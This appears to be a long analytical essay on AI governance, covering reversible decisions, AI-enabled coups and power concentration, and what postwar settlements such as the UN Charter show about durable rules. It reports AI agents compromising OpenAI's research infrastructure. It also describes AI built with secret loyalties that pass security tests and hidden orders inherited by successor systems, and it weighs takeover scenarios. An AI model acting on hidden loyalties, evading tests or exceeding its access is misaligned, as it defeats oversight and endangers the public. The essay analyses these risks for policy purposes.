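In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Keeping such a commitment puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this kind of competition can lead careful companies to lower their standards.

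Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules would address the problem more directly because they would also bind rivals.

Anthropic could restore its promise tomorrow, but some of the effects of withdrawing it would be harder to undo. Companies are more willing to promise a pause when they don't know which of them will be ahead, and after one company has withdrawn such a promise, others may doubt the next one.

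A company can still pause without having promised to. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. This is the best kind of decision to make in haste, because it stopped a possible danger and OpenAI could easily reverse it.

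Pausing work on one model doesn't necessarily slow a company down much, though. In August OpenAI put extra restrictions on its Astra model. The following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of that drop.

### Postponed rules

The European Union's main rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

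The EU can change the dates again, so this decision is reversible too, but passing another amendment would take time. Many of the consequences will also be permanent for the people affected. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of a faulty system in 2027 won't get it back when the rules take effect.

The faster AI advances, the more serious the delay is. Sixteen months is a short wait by the standards of European law. But if AI advances at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it will make 32 months' worth of progress in that time. At ten times the earlier pace, it would make more than 13 years' worth, and the rules could be out of date before anyone had to follow them.

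### Secret weaknesses

Some hasty decisions would be about how to handle what AI discovers. Suppose a company's models found serious weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The company would have to decide, perhaps within days, whether to publish them, and its government might ask it to keep them secret and stop looking for more.

Stopping the search would be easy to reverse. But in the meantime the company would learn nothing about which other systems were weak, while its rivals could keep searching.

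Keeping the findings secret would also be reversible, because the company could publish them later, but it couldn't make them secret again after publishing them. That is a good reason to begin with secrecy when people have to decide quickly, but it doesn't determine how long the secrecy should last. Organisations may need years to replace weak encryption, and they can't start until they know which systems are weak.

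The company also could not count on being the only one to know. Secrecy keeps both options open only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and the company might not realise when that has happened.

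## Would concentrated power narrow the range of futures?

If only one company knew how to break the world's encryption, it could read almost anyone's messages until somebody else caught up. Advanced AI could give a few people similar leads in many fields at once, including weapons and persuasion. They might use those leads to take control of everything and then rule out futures that most other people would have preferred.

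Power is far more spread out today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country has more than a quarter of world output, no company has as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Different kinds of power also tend to belong to different people. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on LessWrong, follows the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing power into ideological, economic, military and political. An FBI official may have plenty of political power and still struggle to become rich or famous. But churches, firms, armies and ministries all depend on large numbers of people, and AI could replace many of the people in each.

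### Coups without accomplices

Anyone planning a coup today needs accomplices. Soldiers usually want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Political scientists therefore model coups as coordination games. Accomplices also make a plot harder to keep secret. If a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 5% chance of informing on the others, it has only a 36% chance of staying secret.

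Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could free plotters from this need. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpasses top human experts could remove that check in three ways:

- Leaders of a government or army replace their staff with AI that is loyal to them personally.
- The head of an AI project builds AI with a secret loyalty, which passes its security tests and acts on its hidden orders later.
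- A few people get exclusive access to superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.

Personal loyalty is most dangerous in an army. A head of state could press for military robots to put the leader's orders above the law, and an arms race could give officials an excuse to skip safeguards. Secret loyalties could pass from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI could tell it to make its successors secretly loyal, and those successors would design later systems. People with exclusive access needn't deceive anyone at first, since they can build up their power until a coup becomes possible.

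In each case the plotters no longer need many people to cooperate with them during the coup. They wouldn't need many afterwards either, and could even replace the humans who had supported them.

Mature democracies almost never have coups, but their protection may depend on coups needing people to carry them out. According to the LessWrong map, the protection comes from a government's legitimacy, the many officials who can block an order, and professional norms among soldiers and civil servants, all of which work by leading people to refuse to take part.

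Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that hard power is much more difficult to seize than AI safety researchers assume. Steckler was writing about rogue AI, but much of the argument applies to human plotters too. The US military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment without an internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other gear, and says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

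These obstacles would be more likely to stop a hacker than a president, because a head of government doesn't have to break into the army's equipment and could order loyal replacements over successive budgets. But slow replacement gives legislatures and courts years to object, so Steckler's argument is strongest if AI doesn't also make new weapons faster to build.

### The first AGI project

Davidson and colleagues suggest in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), the LessWrong post that introduced their study, that the best strategy for someone who wants to rule the world may be to stage a coup in whichever country leads in AI and continue from there.

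Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a route that doesn't require a coup. It argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if

1. people can align AGI, and the project's board has the final say over what it obeys,
2. an intelligence explosion quickly turns that AGI into superintelligence,
3. superintelligence gives the project a decisive advantage, for example by letting it disarm other militaries without bloodshed or sabotage rival projects, and
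4. nobody stops it in time.

The project would then decide what happened to the rest of the world. It could hand power back, perhaps by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that a given lead in time becomes a much larger lead in ability once AI speeds up AI research. The top AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, which may make the third premise look doubtful. But if research ran at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present rate. Police and armies might then have to rely on one company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

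Whether anyone could stop the project depends on who runs it. A private company is the easiest to stop, because its government starts with far more force and can monitor it or take it over. A government project has no higher authority over it, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts needed for making chips, until the government shared its models. A consortium of governments might include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would have less to threaten it with.

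Forethought still leans towards a consortium, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States probably wouldn't give up as much power as a global democracy would require. It would also make the consortium temporary, so that the members could design permanent institutions later with AI's help. Forethought holds these views only weakly. A temporary consortium is safe only if its leaders can't use their time in charge to make their power permanent.

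### How a small lead widens

A country could also gain a decisive advantage without attacking or sabotaging anyone. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AGI could make growth speed up over time. A rich economy could build more AI workers and robots, which would make it richer and let it build still more. In the simplest version, output after *t* years is

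*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose the larger of two economies begins by growing at 3.3% a year. The formula would give it infinite output after 30 years, which is impossible, so suppose too that no economy can double faster than some top speed. Once both countries have reached that speed, their shares stop changing. The larger one ends up with:

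| Fastest possible doubling | If it starts with 51% | If it starts with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 51% | 60% |
| Every 10 years | 52% | 74% |
| Every 2 years | 60% | 99.5% |
| Every year | 70% | over 99.9% |
| Every 6 months | 85% | over 99.9% |
| Every month | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A country that starts with 60% of world output could end up with nearly all of it if output doubles every two years, while one that starts with 51% would need output to double every few months. Forethought finds it plausible that technology will eventually allow output to double within weeks, though most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

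The model also assumes that the two economies don't trade with anyone else or copy each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States above that level. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

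A more serious objection is that countries that are behind can copy inventions made elsewhere, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by selling foreign factories advice on how to build better robots. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to block those sales, which would make its own citizens poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a government might do this if a small group had already seized control of it, or if a group of democracies wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind.

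A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that secrets will be easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because there will be no employees to leak them. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade. That exception is large, because other countries would have strong reason to do either if they could see what was happening.

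Potential members of a bloc might also worry about the precedent it would set. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc at all. The risk is smaller when the bloc is a single country, because its government can stop half the population from breaking away.

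A company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machinery, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion worth. To catch up before a nine-month monopoly ends, the company would have to double its machinery every month. Forethought at first expected machinery to double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate catching up would take more than eight years. It now finds faster doubling more plausible.

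### A 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 26 November 2026) estimates a 23% chance, approximately, that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control is about 12%.

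According to nonplus, most of this risk comes from routes that include a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. 80,000 Hours warns that giving officials more oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. If nonplus is right about where most of the risk lies, that could be a bad trade-off unless someone also oversees the officials.

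The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus calls the ranges wide. Small changes to the inputs of such a model can greatly change the result. If a route has four steps, each with a 50% chance, the whole route has about a 6% chance. With 60% per step, that rises to 13%, and with 40% it falls to less than 3%.

Other people's figures differ even more. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, puts the chance that the world is heading by default for stable autocracy at over 50%, relying on a simulation of how quickly AI displaces workers. The two estimates don't directly conflict, since an autocracy in one country is very different from 25 people controlling everybody's future, but there is no record of past cases to test either against.

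Power may also stay spread out. AI research might not speed up enough to give anyone a lasting lead, and voters, journalists and wealthy rivals would resist losing their influence. Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that AI could even shift power towards citizens by making it easier to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their own past statements. People might also hesitate to stage a coup with AI that could turn on them. The 23% estimate leaves out that deterrent because it assumes alignment is solved. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could lose their influence even if nobody seized power.

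### What a ruler might still do

If a small group gained control, its members could still give power back, spend centuries thinking about ethics, or share the universe with people whose goals differ from theirs. Some rulers might have taken over reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI. Rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, and could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing themselves.

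So concentrated power makes few futures impossible, but it can make many too unlikely to count as reachable. Before the takeover, many different people might have gained power, and they would have taken the world in different directions. Afterwards, the only futures left are those that the new ruler, or someone the ruler chooses, might come to want. If there is a 10% chance that the ruler restores shared government, futures that need it are still reachable, but they have lost most of their probability. A ruler who set up the kind of AI enforcers described earlier could eliminate even that chance.

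How much is lost therefore depends on what kind of person rules, and seizures of power tend to favor ruthless people. Suppose one person in a hundred is ruthless, and such people are 50 times as likely as others to seize power when they get the chance. Then about a third of those who seize power will be ruthless. If they are 500 times as likely, more than four-fifths will be. The gentler routes to power in Forethought's accounts, such as a lawful AGI project that ends up in charge, probably select less strongly for ruthlessness, though people would still compete to lead the project.

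Good intentions may not last either. Once rulers are secure, they lose nothing by breaking promises that have become inconvenient. If a ruler planned to hand over power after ten years but had a 5% chance each year of abandoning the plan, the chance of a handover would be about 60%.

Reflection is also harder without critics. A dictator's friends and advisers depend on the dictator, and AI advisers may learn to flatter. If even two leaders from rival factions shared power, each would have someone who could safely disagree. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. It concedes that rulers who cared about getting ethics right might reflect more than an ordinary society would, but they would draw on far fewer people's experience.

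A small group is also likely to lack rare values. If one person in 10,000 has a particular moral insight, a group of 25 has only a 0.25% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. The 0.25% figure is too high, because it assumes the group is a random sample of humanity, and 25 people who seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds and opinions. They could ask AI to search for insights they lacked, but only if they already suspected they might be wrong.

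Concentrated power similarly limits trade. Under a single ruler, a minority that cares about distant galaxies owns nothing it could trade for them, so it can get them only as a gift from the ruler.

### Why fewer might be safer

All of this favours spreading power widely, unless somebody with a share of it can destroy everything. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, describes a "Misuse Doom" in which AI ends the world by doing what its operator asks. A terrorist group might use AI to start a pandemic. A legitimate laboratory could also cause one by accident, if AI let it run many more experiments on dangerous pathogens. Aligning AI to obey its operator doesn't help with the terrorists, because the AI is doing what they intend.

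Borretti also sorts worlds with obedient superintelligence by how many such systems exist. One system leads to a world state, and a few lead to concentrated power. Borretti calls a world with many of them "MAD World", presumably after mutually assured destruction.

Dispersed power can also cause a race. When several companies are level, each has less time to spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. Cotra would like to prevent any company from gaining unaccountable power, but recognizes this drawback and is less interested in keeping companies level than in requiring them to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance.

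A single developer could slow down without losing to anybody, and if only one country had power, there could be no war between great powers. But the world would first have to reach that point, and the contest to become the only developer could be more dangerous than ordinary competition, because people take more risks when winning is worth more.

### Offence and defence

Which danger is greater depends largely on how easy irreparable harm is to do and to prevent. Suppose a group of people divides the distant galaxies equally. One person in 10,000 would use them for something very good, and another one in 10,000 for something worthless. Everyone else sells to these two kinds of buyer, who end up with equal amounts on average. If nobody is interested in the galaxies, they go to waste.

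Now add that one person in a million would wreck everything if they could. The average share of the galaxies that somebody puts to good use is then:

| People who share power | Nobody can wreck everything | Anyone in the group can | Defences stop 9,999 attempts in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
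| 1 million | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 0% | 22% |

The rates are invented, but the table supports part of each side's argument. A group of 25 does badly in every column because it probably contains nobody with the right values. Giving everyone alive the power to wreck everything is even worse. With good defences, a million people can share power almost safely, but with eight billion there is still a serious risk that a rare attempt gets through. If good values are common, say in one person in ten, concentrating power in a small group is much less harmful.

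The table also treats having a say as the same as having access to dangerous technology, but people can have one without the other. Forethought's coalition of democracies could keep one closely guarded AI that answered to hundreds of millions of voters, none of whom could use it to make a virus. Forethought points out that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. If the aim is to include rare values, most of the gain comes well before everybody has a vote, although people who are left out could still fairly call their exclusion unjust.

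Strong defences let weak countries survive next to strong ones, which keeps more kinds of future reachable. But they would protect an established tyranny from its neighbours just as well. If attack is easier than defence, a world of many powers may not last long, since one of them could conquer the rest. Good defences are therefore most valuable if they arrive while power is still spread out.

With a single guarded AI, a plotter would also have only one system to capture. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose there are three providers, and each one's AI has a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. If a coup succeeds only when all three AIs are disloyal, using three providers instead of one lowers the chance of a successful coup from 10% to 0.1%. But if one disloyal AI can defeat the other two, the chance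 rises to about 27%.

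## What postwar settlements show about how long early decisions last

Governments that want to stop anyone from monopolising AI will have to agree on rules, perhaps within a few months and in the middle of a crisis. Those rules might outlast the crisis by decades or collapse as soon as a powerful country finds them inconvenient. The best historical evidence comes from the settlements after great wars, when a few governments redesigned the international system in a hurry. Diplomats negotiated the Charter of the United Nations in about ten months in 1944 and 1945. It gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions, and they still have both 81 years later.

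### Critical junctures

Political scientists call periods like this critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The period only has to be short relative to its effects, so a decade could be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the next year. Slow changes that eventually pass a threshold don't count, because nobody has unusual influence over them at any one moment. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would therefore not be a critical juncture, but a hurried treaty on AI could be.

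Capoccia and Kelemen think political scientists have copied economists' models of path dependence too closely. In a political crisis, a few powerful people usually matter more than many small accidents. In Arthur's hypothetical example of an island where everyone is new to driving, a dog in the road might decide which side everybody uses. In much of Europe, politicians and generals decided which side people would use. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it from Spain to Poland.

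A critical juncture needn't lead to change. If leaders seriously considered a reform and narrowly rejected it, their choice may have mattered as much as adopting it would have. People who study only successful reforms miss these cases, and so get a biased idea of what makes reform succeed.

Capoccia and Kelemen also suggest a way to score how critical a period was:

*criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)*

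*P₀* is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the period, and *P₁* is its probability afterwards. *T₀* is the length of the period, and *T₁* is the time from its end to the outcome. A period scores highly if it made an unlikely outcome almost certain and its effects lasted much longer than it did. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to clarify what people disagree about when they name different turning points. They don't expect historians to calculate real scores, since nobody knows the probabilities.

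### Why winners tie their own hands

A country that has just won a major war has little obvious reason to accept rules that limit it. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes the winner's new power as a windfall and says the winner can dominate other countries, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order.

A lasting order needs the cooperation of weaker countries, which fear that a war's winner will either bully or desert them. The winner can reassure them by joining institutions that restrict what it may do. In exchange, they commit to arrangements that favor the winner and may keep favoring it after its lead has shrunk. Ikenberry admits that their acceptance is puzzling, since they could wait for the winner to decline and then ask for better terms. He answers that the further behind they are, the more they need protection now.

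He expects the bargain to work best when the winner is far ahead and the countries involved are democracies. Foreigners can watch a democracy argue about its policies and can lobby its policymakers, so its promises are easier to believe. The best arrangements, like a constitution, limit what anyone can do with a temporary advantage. A party that loses an election will accept the result if it expects to compete again, and a weak country may accept a strong one's leadership for similar reasons.

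Ikenberry thinks all this describes the alliances and economic institutions that the rich democracies built after 1945. The description fits the Security Council less well. The veto protects each permanent member from the other four, but it also gives the winners of one war an open-ended advantage over every other country.

### Ten months in 1944 and 1945

Much of the work on the Charter happened before the negotiations began. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, trace it to a small group in the US State Department that started planning in 1939 and worked in earnest from 1942. One committee met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943, the group had a draft with a small council to handle security, a veto for the great powers, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. (The note is a Forethought publication based on 20 hours of research. Specialists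 haven't reviewed it, and its conclusions are tentative.)

Representatives of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China discussed these plans at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington from August to October 1944. They settled most of the structure but couldn't agree on the scope of the veto. The Soviet Union wanted a great power to be able to block action even in a dispute it was party to.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached a compromise on the Security Council veto at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member that was a party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but could still veto sanctions or military action against itself. Stalin also committed the Soviet Union to joining the United Nations.

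The conference that produced the final text opened in San Francisco on 25 April, less than two weeks after Roosevelt died and Harry Truman took over. Fifty countries eventually signed. Many smaller countries objected fiercely to the veto, but the great powers could block any amendment they disliked. In *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter*, Haner (2026) argues that the smaller countries accepted the veto only because they expected a conference to review the Charter within ten years. John Foster Dulles, a member of the American delegation, later acknowledged that the review provision had made agreement possible.

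The delegates signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. Twenty days later, American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. Almost none of the delegates had known about the bomb, so they designed a system for keeping the peace without considering the weapon that would dominate international security for the next half-century.

### The veto and France's seat

Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was close to inevitable. The US Congress would not have approved membership without one, and an American veto meant the Soviet Union had to have one too. Planners also expected the UN to command large armed forces, which made each great power more anxious to control how the Security Council would use them. Haner writes that even the United States opposed an absolute veto and conceded it to win Soviet membership. Both accounts can be right, because the Americans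 wanted a veto but would have accepted a narrower one.

France's permanent seat was much less certain, and France was reluctant to accept it. Churchill pressed for it because he wanted another strong European country on the Council. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think he mainly wanted to balance American influence among the Western allies, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* (updated in September 2026) emphasises his wish for a buffer against Germany or the Soviet Union. China's seat owed a lot to Roosevelt, who insisted on including China as one of four "policemen" of the postwar world.

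Suppose that in the summer of 1944 there was a 90% chance that the great powers would have a veto today, and a 30% chance that France would have a permanent seat. Suppose the finished Charter raised both to 99%. With ten months of negotiation and 81 years of effects, the formula for criticalness gives the negotiations a score of 0.4 for the veto and 3.1 for France's seat. The probabilities are invented, but van der Merwe and Hadshar's judgement implies something like them. The negotiators probably had much more influence over France's seat than over the veto, even though the veto has shaped the UN far more.

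They also left open how countries would use the veto. It covers all matters except "procedural" ones, and the Charter doesn't define these clearly. Within a few years, the Soviet Union was using its veto to keep out new members as well as to block action on wars. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think a narrower practice might have developed, though the Cold War made that unlikely.

### What lasted at the UN

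Governments have enlarged the Security Council only once. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to raise its membership from 11 to 15 by adding four temporary seats. Of the five permanent members, France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five later ratified it, and it took effect in August 1965. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, suggests they gave way because decolonisation had brought so many new members into the UN. But the change left their vetoes intact, and it is easier to accept more members than to give up a privilege.

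Larger changes have happened without any amendment. The Charter seems to require all five permanent members to vote in favour of a decision, but the Council lets a decision pass when one of them abstains. The People's Republic took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991. So the Charter's wording and its list of permanent members have lasted better than the governments that signed it.

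Some of what the founders wrote never took effect. Under Article 43 of the Charter, members were to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" promising troops to the Council. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that no such agreement exists. The committee meant to advise on commanding these troops still meets, but it has had no formal business since it reported in 1948 that it couldn't do its job. Ryan observes that countries have rarely applied the abstention rule from Yalta.

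### The review that never came

The Charter's founders planned for it to be reconsidered. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council (originally seven) can call a conference to review the whole text, and no permanent member can veto the decision. If nobody had called one by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal would automatically go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly and seven Council members would be enough to approve it.

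When the question came up, the Assembly decided in November 1955 to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". The Council agreed a month later, despite a Soviet vote against. After 71 years, the conference has still not been held.

Even if a conference agreed on proposals, they would take effect only if two-thirds of the members ratified them, now 129 of 193, including all five permanent members. The same rule applies to amendments proposed without a conference. More than 140 of today's members weren't among the 51 founders. According to Haner, 148 countries called for UN reform at the Assembly's 2025 session. Ryan still thinks a conference would be worth holding, because it could put the permanent members under public pressure and agree on commitments that need no ratification.

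The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had a weaker clause. Its assembly could advise members to reconsider outdated treaties, but this never led to a revision.

A review clause worked better in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. It required members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend the treaty permanently or for a limited time. Because the treaty's future depended on that decision, they met on schedule in 1995, and they made the treaty permanent. A deadline like this can force governments to reconsider a settlement but can't make them loosen it.

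If AI rules had a review clause like Article 109 of the UN Charter, they would stay in force by default, so anyone who benefited from them could keep them by delaying the review. An expiry date would instead require the people who wanted to keep the rules to act, but the rules might lapse at a bad time, as a temporary ban on missions beyond the Solar System might.

### Fixed exchange rates

A year before the San Francisco conference, delegates from 44 countries spent three weeks in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, redesigning the world's monetary system. Engelsberg Ideas' *World order* explains that they wanted people to be able to exchange currencies freely again without returning to the rigid gold standard. Each country would fix its currency's value against the dollar and could change that rate if its economy was badly out of balance. The United States would exchange other governments' dollars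 for gold at $35 an ounce. A new International Monetary Fund (IMF) would supervise the system, and a new World Bank would lend money for reconstruction.

The arrangement's success weakened it, because growing trade made other countries want more dollars while the American gold supply didn't grow to match. By 1971, foreigners held several times as many dollars as the gold could cover, so those who waited to ask for gold might not get it. On 15 August, President Nixon announced that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. Governments tried to rescue fixed exchange rates but gave up within two years.

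The promise to exchange dollars for gold lasted 27 years. The system worked as its designers intended for less than half of that time, because the main European currencies didn't become freely exchangeable until the end of 1958.

The IMF and the World Bank outlived the US promise to exchange dollars for gold, which could last only as long as the US was able and willing to keep it. An organisation with staff and money can find new work. The IMF turned to lending to countries in financial crises, and the World Bank had already moved on from rebuilding Europe to financing poorer countries.

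### Options that closed

Well before anyone used the atomic bomb, some of the physicists who built it were thinking about how to control it. A group in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wrote to hundreds of American and British leaders in favour of world government. After Hiroshima, many other people took the idea seriously.

In early 1946, a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write for the US government proposed that an international authority control all the material needed to make atomic bombs. The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a revised version to the UN in June. He insisted that no country be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Its opposition had stopped the plan by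 the end of December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

Delegates had hastily agreed to the Security Council veto before they knew about the bomb, and by 1946 it was one of the main obstacles to international control of atomic weapons. But the Soviet Union was already trying to build a bomb and might have rejected the Baruch Plan even if the veto had never existed. If so, international control was never within reach.

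The scientists were also less prepared than the diplomats. The State Department had a nearly complete draft of the UN more than a year before the San Francisco conference. When the bombs fell on Japan, the scientists had a principle but no detailed plan, and governments wrote one for them. Within a few years, strategists had developed the rival theory that countries with nuclear weapons would deter each other from attacking, and world government came to seem naive.

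A modest version of international control did survive. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites but doesn't own the world's uranium. Chesterman describes a similar outcome for aviation, where some planners hoped for an international air force but got an agreement to oversee civilian flights.

### 1815 and 1919

After defeating Napoleon, the European powers spent about nine months redrawing the continent's borders at the Congress of Vienna. They also agreed to keep consulting each other, and their leaders met about thirty times over the next century. Ikenberry sees the settlement as the first serious attempt to restrain great powers through institutions. A proposed guarantee of everyone's security failed, mainly because undemocratic governments couldn't make binding promises. Much of Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on the moods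 of Tsar Alexander I.

After the Congress of Vienna, the great powers avoided war with each other for almost 40 years, until Britain and France fought Russia in Crimea. Some of the Congress's smaller decisions lasted much longer. Switzerland is still neutral, and the commission that the Congress set up to oversee shipping on the Rhine still exists.

In 1919 the victors of the First World War finished their treaty with Germany in just over five months. Under Ikenberry's theory, they had a better chance of reaching an institutional bargain than the victors of 1815, because most of them were democracies. He thinks such a bargain was within reach and blames its failure on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed opportunities. The US Senate kept the country out of Wilson's League of Nations. In 1931, less than 12 years after the League began, Japan invaded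 Manchuria and the League failed to stop it. One part of the settlement, the International Labour Organization, survives as a UN agency.

| Settlement | Time taken to decide | What lasted | What broke, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1815 | 9 months | Swiss neutrality; the Rhine commission | Peace among the great powers, until rivalry led to war in Crimea |
| Paris, 1919 | 5 months | The International Labour Organization | The League, which lacked the United States and couldn't restrain other great powers |
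| Bretton Woods, 1944 | 3 weeks | The IMF and the World Bank | Fixed exchange rates, because the United States had too little gold |
| UN Charter, 1945 | 10 months | The five permanent seats and the veto | The plan for UN forces, because of the Cold War |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 6 months, without agreement | No direct result, though governments founded an inspection agency in 1957 | International control, because of Soviet and American distrust |

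(The times leave out preparation, which took years for both the UN and Bretton Woods.)

The parts of postwar settlements that lasted were usually narrower than what the founders had most hoped for, and they seldom required a great power to give up anything important. The Security Council didn't require that either, but it is an exception to the first part of the pattern because the great powers cared intensely about the veto.

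### How much this proves

People study the UN Charter partly because it survived. Ikenberry counts five great postwar settlements since 1648. If each had only a 20% chance of lasting 80 years, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one did. Finding one that lasted is therefore weak evidence that settlements usually last.

Adding the failures helps, but the sample is still tiny. Suppose the main political arrangement lasted 80 years in one of the three cases (1815, 1919 and 1945). Someone who started with no idea how often this happens should then be 90% confident that the true rate is between 10% and 75%. The cases aren't independent either, because the people who planned the UN had studied why the League failed. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that this kind of learning complicates any comparison between crises that happen at different times.

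It is also hard to tell whether the agreement itself made anything last. Realists, such as the political scientist Robert Gilpin, think international rules reflect the distribution of power and change when that distribution changes. On this view, the veto has survived because the countries that hold it are powerful, and it would have lasted about as well even if nobody had written it down.

Power alone doesn't explain why France and Britain still have permanent seats on the UN Security Council. India, Japan and Germany all have larger economies than France, but none has a permanent seat. France and Britain seem to have kept theirs largely because the Charter lets them block any amendment that would take their seats away.

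But how much influence a seat gives a country depends a lot on that country's power. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 162 vetoes by Russia (including the Soviet Union's) and 95 by the United States up to August 2026, whereas France and Britain have not used theirs since 1989. The Charter also could not make any country supply the promised troops. Its text has been effective in determining who sits on the Security Council, but not in making powerful countries do things they don't want to do.

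Ikenberry's best evidence against the realists comes from after the Cold War, when NATO, the Western military alliance, survived the loss of the enemy it was built to resist, and Germany and Japan did not go back to competing with the United States for military power. He wrote that in 2000, and later events have been a harder test of the theory. He returned to it in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), which covers the Iraq War, the rise of China and the first Trump administration's attacks on the postwar order. In *The Rise and Decline of a Liberal International Order* (2022), Steinberg attributes that order's decline to the spread of power to more countries and to a political backlash against freer trade and migration. This is closer to what the realists would expect, though it took more than 70 years.

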